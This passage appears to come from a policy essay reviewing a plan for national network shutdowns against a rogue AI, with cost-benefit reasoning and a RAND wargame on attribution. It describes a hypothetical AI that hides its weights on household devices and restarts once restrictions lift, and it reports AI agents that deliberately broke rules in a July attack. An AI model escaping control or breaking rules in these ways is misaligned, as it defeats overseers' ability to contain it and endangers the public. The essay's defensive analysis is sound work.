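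Gruetzemacher wants national circuit-breakers to disconnect by default if somebody tampers with them, because an AI might otherwise disable them first. But then anyone could cause a blackout by tampering with a breaker. That risk is acceptable for a single laboratory, but not for a country's network, where the design would attract saboteurs. He himself considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable for Class 2, since a false alarm could be disastrous.

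The July attack shows how hard it can be to tell an accident from an adversary. It looks like an accident in that the message board was unplanned, but the agents also broke rules deliberately, as an adversary would. Gruetzemacher admits that his plan doesn't cover how to detect an incident or verify what kind it is, even though identifying the kind is the first decision the plan requires.

### When to pull the plug, and when to put it back

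Gruetzemacher proposes that governments use a measure when the damage from the incident is roughly as great as the damage the measure itself would do. This is a sensible start, but it leaves out two kinds of doubt. A shutdown is worth its cost *C* only if

*p × e × D > C*,

where *D* is the damage the AI would otherwise do, *p* is the probability that the threat is real and *e* is the share of the damage that the shutdown would prevent.

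If two weeks without the internet would cost $340 billion, which is a guess, and a shutdown would prevent a third of the damage, then authorities who are 90% sure of the threat can justify a shutdown only if the threatened damage exceeds about $1.1 trillion. If they are only 10% sure, it has to exceed about $10 trillion. The case for a shutdown therefore depends as much on good information as on the size of the danger. A possible threat to human survival would justify action on much weaker evidence, so people may be tempted to describe lesser threats as threats to human survival.

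Reopening the network is just as difficult, because a contained AI may still exist. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that hides pieces of its weights on many household devices, along with a small program that monitors the news. When the program detects reports that governments are lifting the restrictions, it reassembles the model and restarts it. Nobody has shown that an AI could do this, and the model would run very slowly on such devices. But ordinary malware already lies dormant, so governments have to remove the threat before they restore the connections, or they will face it again.

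Gruetzemacher would use Vermeer's hunters at this stage because they are too slow and uncertain to stop an AI during an attack. The surest method would be to leave the old network switched off and replace the equipment, but he thinks hardly anyone would choose this unless the incident had been close to an existential catastrophe.

### Making a shutdown survivable

A threat to shut down the power grid isn't credible if the shutdown would kill millions of people. Gruetzemacher therefore puts much of his hope in resilience, by which he means two kinds of preparation.

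One last-resort measure is to make sure that people can always regain control of the most important machines. Autonomous robots could be designed to stop working unless human-controlled equipment regularly renewed their permission to operate, with the check built into the hardware so that software couldn't override it. Power stations could keep a physical off switch that nobody can operate over a network, and require two people on site to restart the station.

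The plan is also meant to reduce the harm from a shutdown, above all by securing food, medicines and electricity. A supermarket that relies on computers to order its stock may soon run short of food when the network goes down, even if the warehouse is full. Paper procedures, local stores and backup power would help, and would help just as much after a flood, a solar storm or an ordinary cyberattack. This is the best part of the plan because it is useful even if no AI ever goes rogue.

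Gruetzemacher also hopes that strong preparations would deter an AI from trying to seize control. They may deter a system that weighs its chances, but the July agents gave little thought to being caught by people, so relying on deterrence would be unwise.

He calls resilience "highly tractable" compared with slowing down AI development. That is fair for food stocks but more doubtful for his larger aim of securing infrastructure against a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that success would also remove several other dangers, such as a rogue state with an obedient superintelligence, and that even open-weight models would no longer threaten human survival. Security that would solve so many problems at once is unlikely to be easy to achieve.

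### Whose attack is it?

A government may have to choose its response before it knows that an AI is responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND game that tested this situation. In four two-hour sessions, groups of 11 to 14 people played the American president's senior security advisers. They learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, they found out that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

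During the first half, the players' advice depended on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and prepare for a Chinese move elsewhere, such as against Taiwan |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably with China |
| A rogue AI | Cooperate with China quickly to lock down networks |

The United States can't easily mobilise against China and ask it for help at the same time. If it wrongly blamed China for a rogue AI's actions, it could waste a week and even start a conflict with the country whose help would be most valuable against the AI.

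OpenAI took at least eight days to discover its own part in the July attack, about as long as attribution took in the game. OpenAI came forward, which a criminal gang or a hostile state wouldn't have done.

Four short games can't predict what a real government would do, especially since about two-thirds of the players were analysts rather than current or former officials. But any president would face the same conflict between the responses.

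The players also looked for steps that would be right whoever was responsible. They settled on strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. In every session they wanted to shut down particular systems rather than everything, but doubted that the government knew which ones to shut down or had the means to do so. Many of these systems belong to private companies, and some come from abroad. Some players suggested building physical off switches into them, while others worried about how these would affect security and civil rights.

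Much of what the players asked for would cost little compared with a shutdown. They wanted a list of the infrastructure to disconnect first, agreements with the companies that run it, a way to communicate that doesn't depend on compromised networks, and a channel to China set up in advance. With these, a government could at least cut off one water company's control system on the first day, without first determining whether the attacker was a person or a machine.
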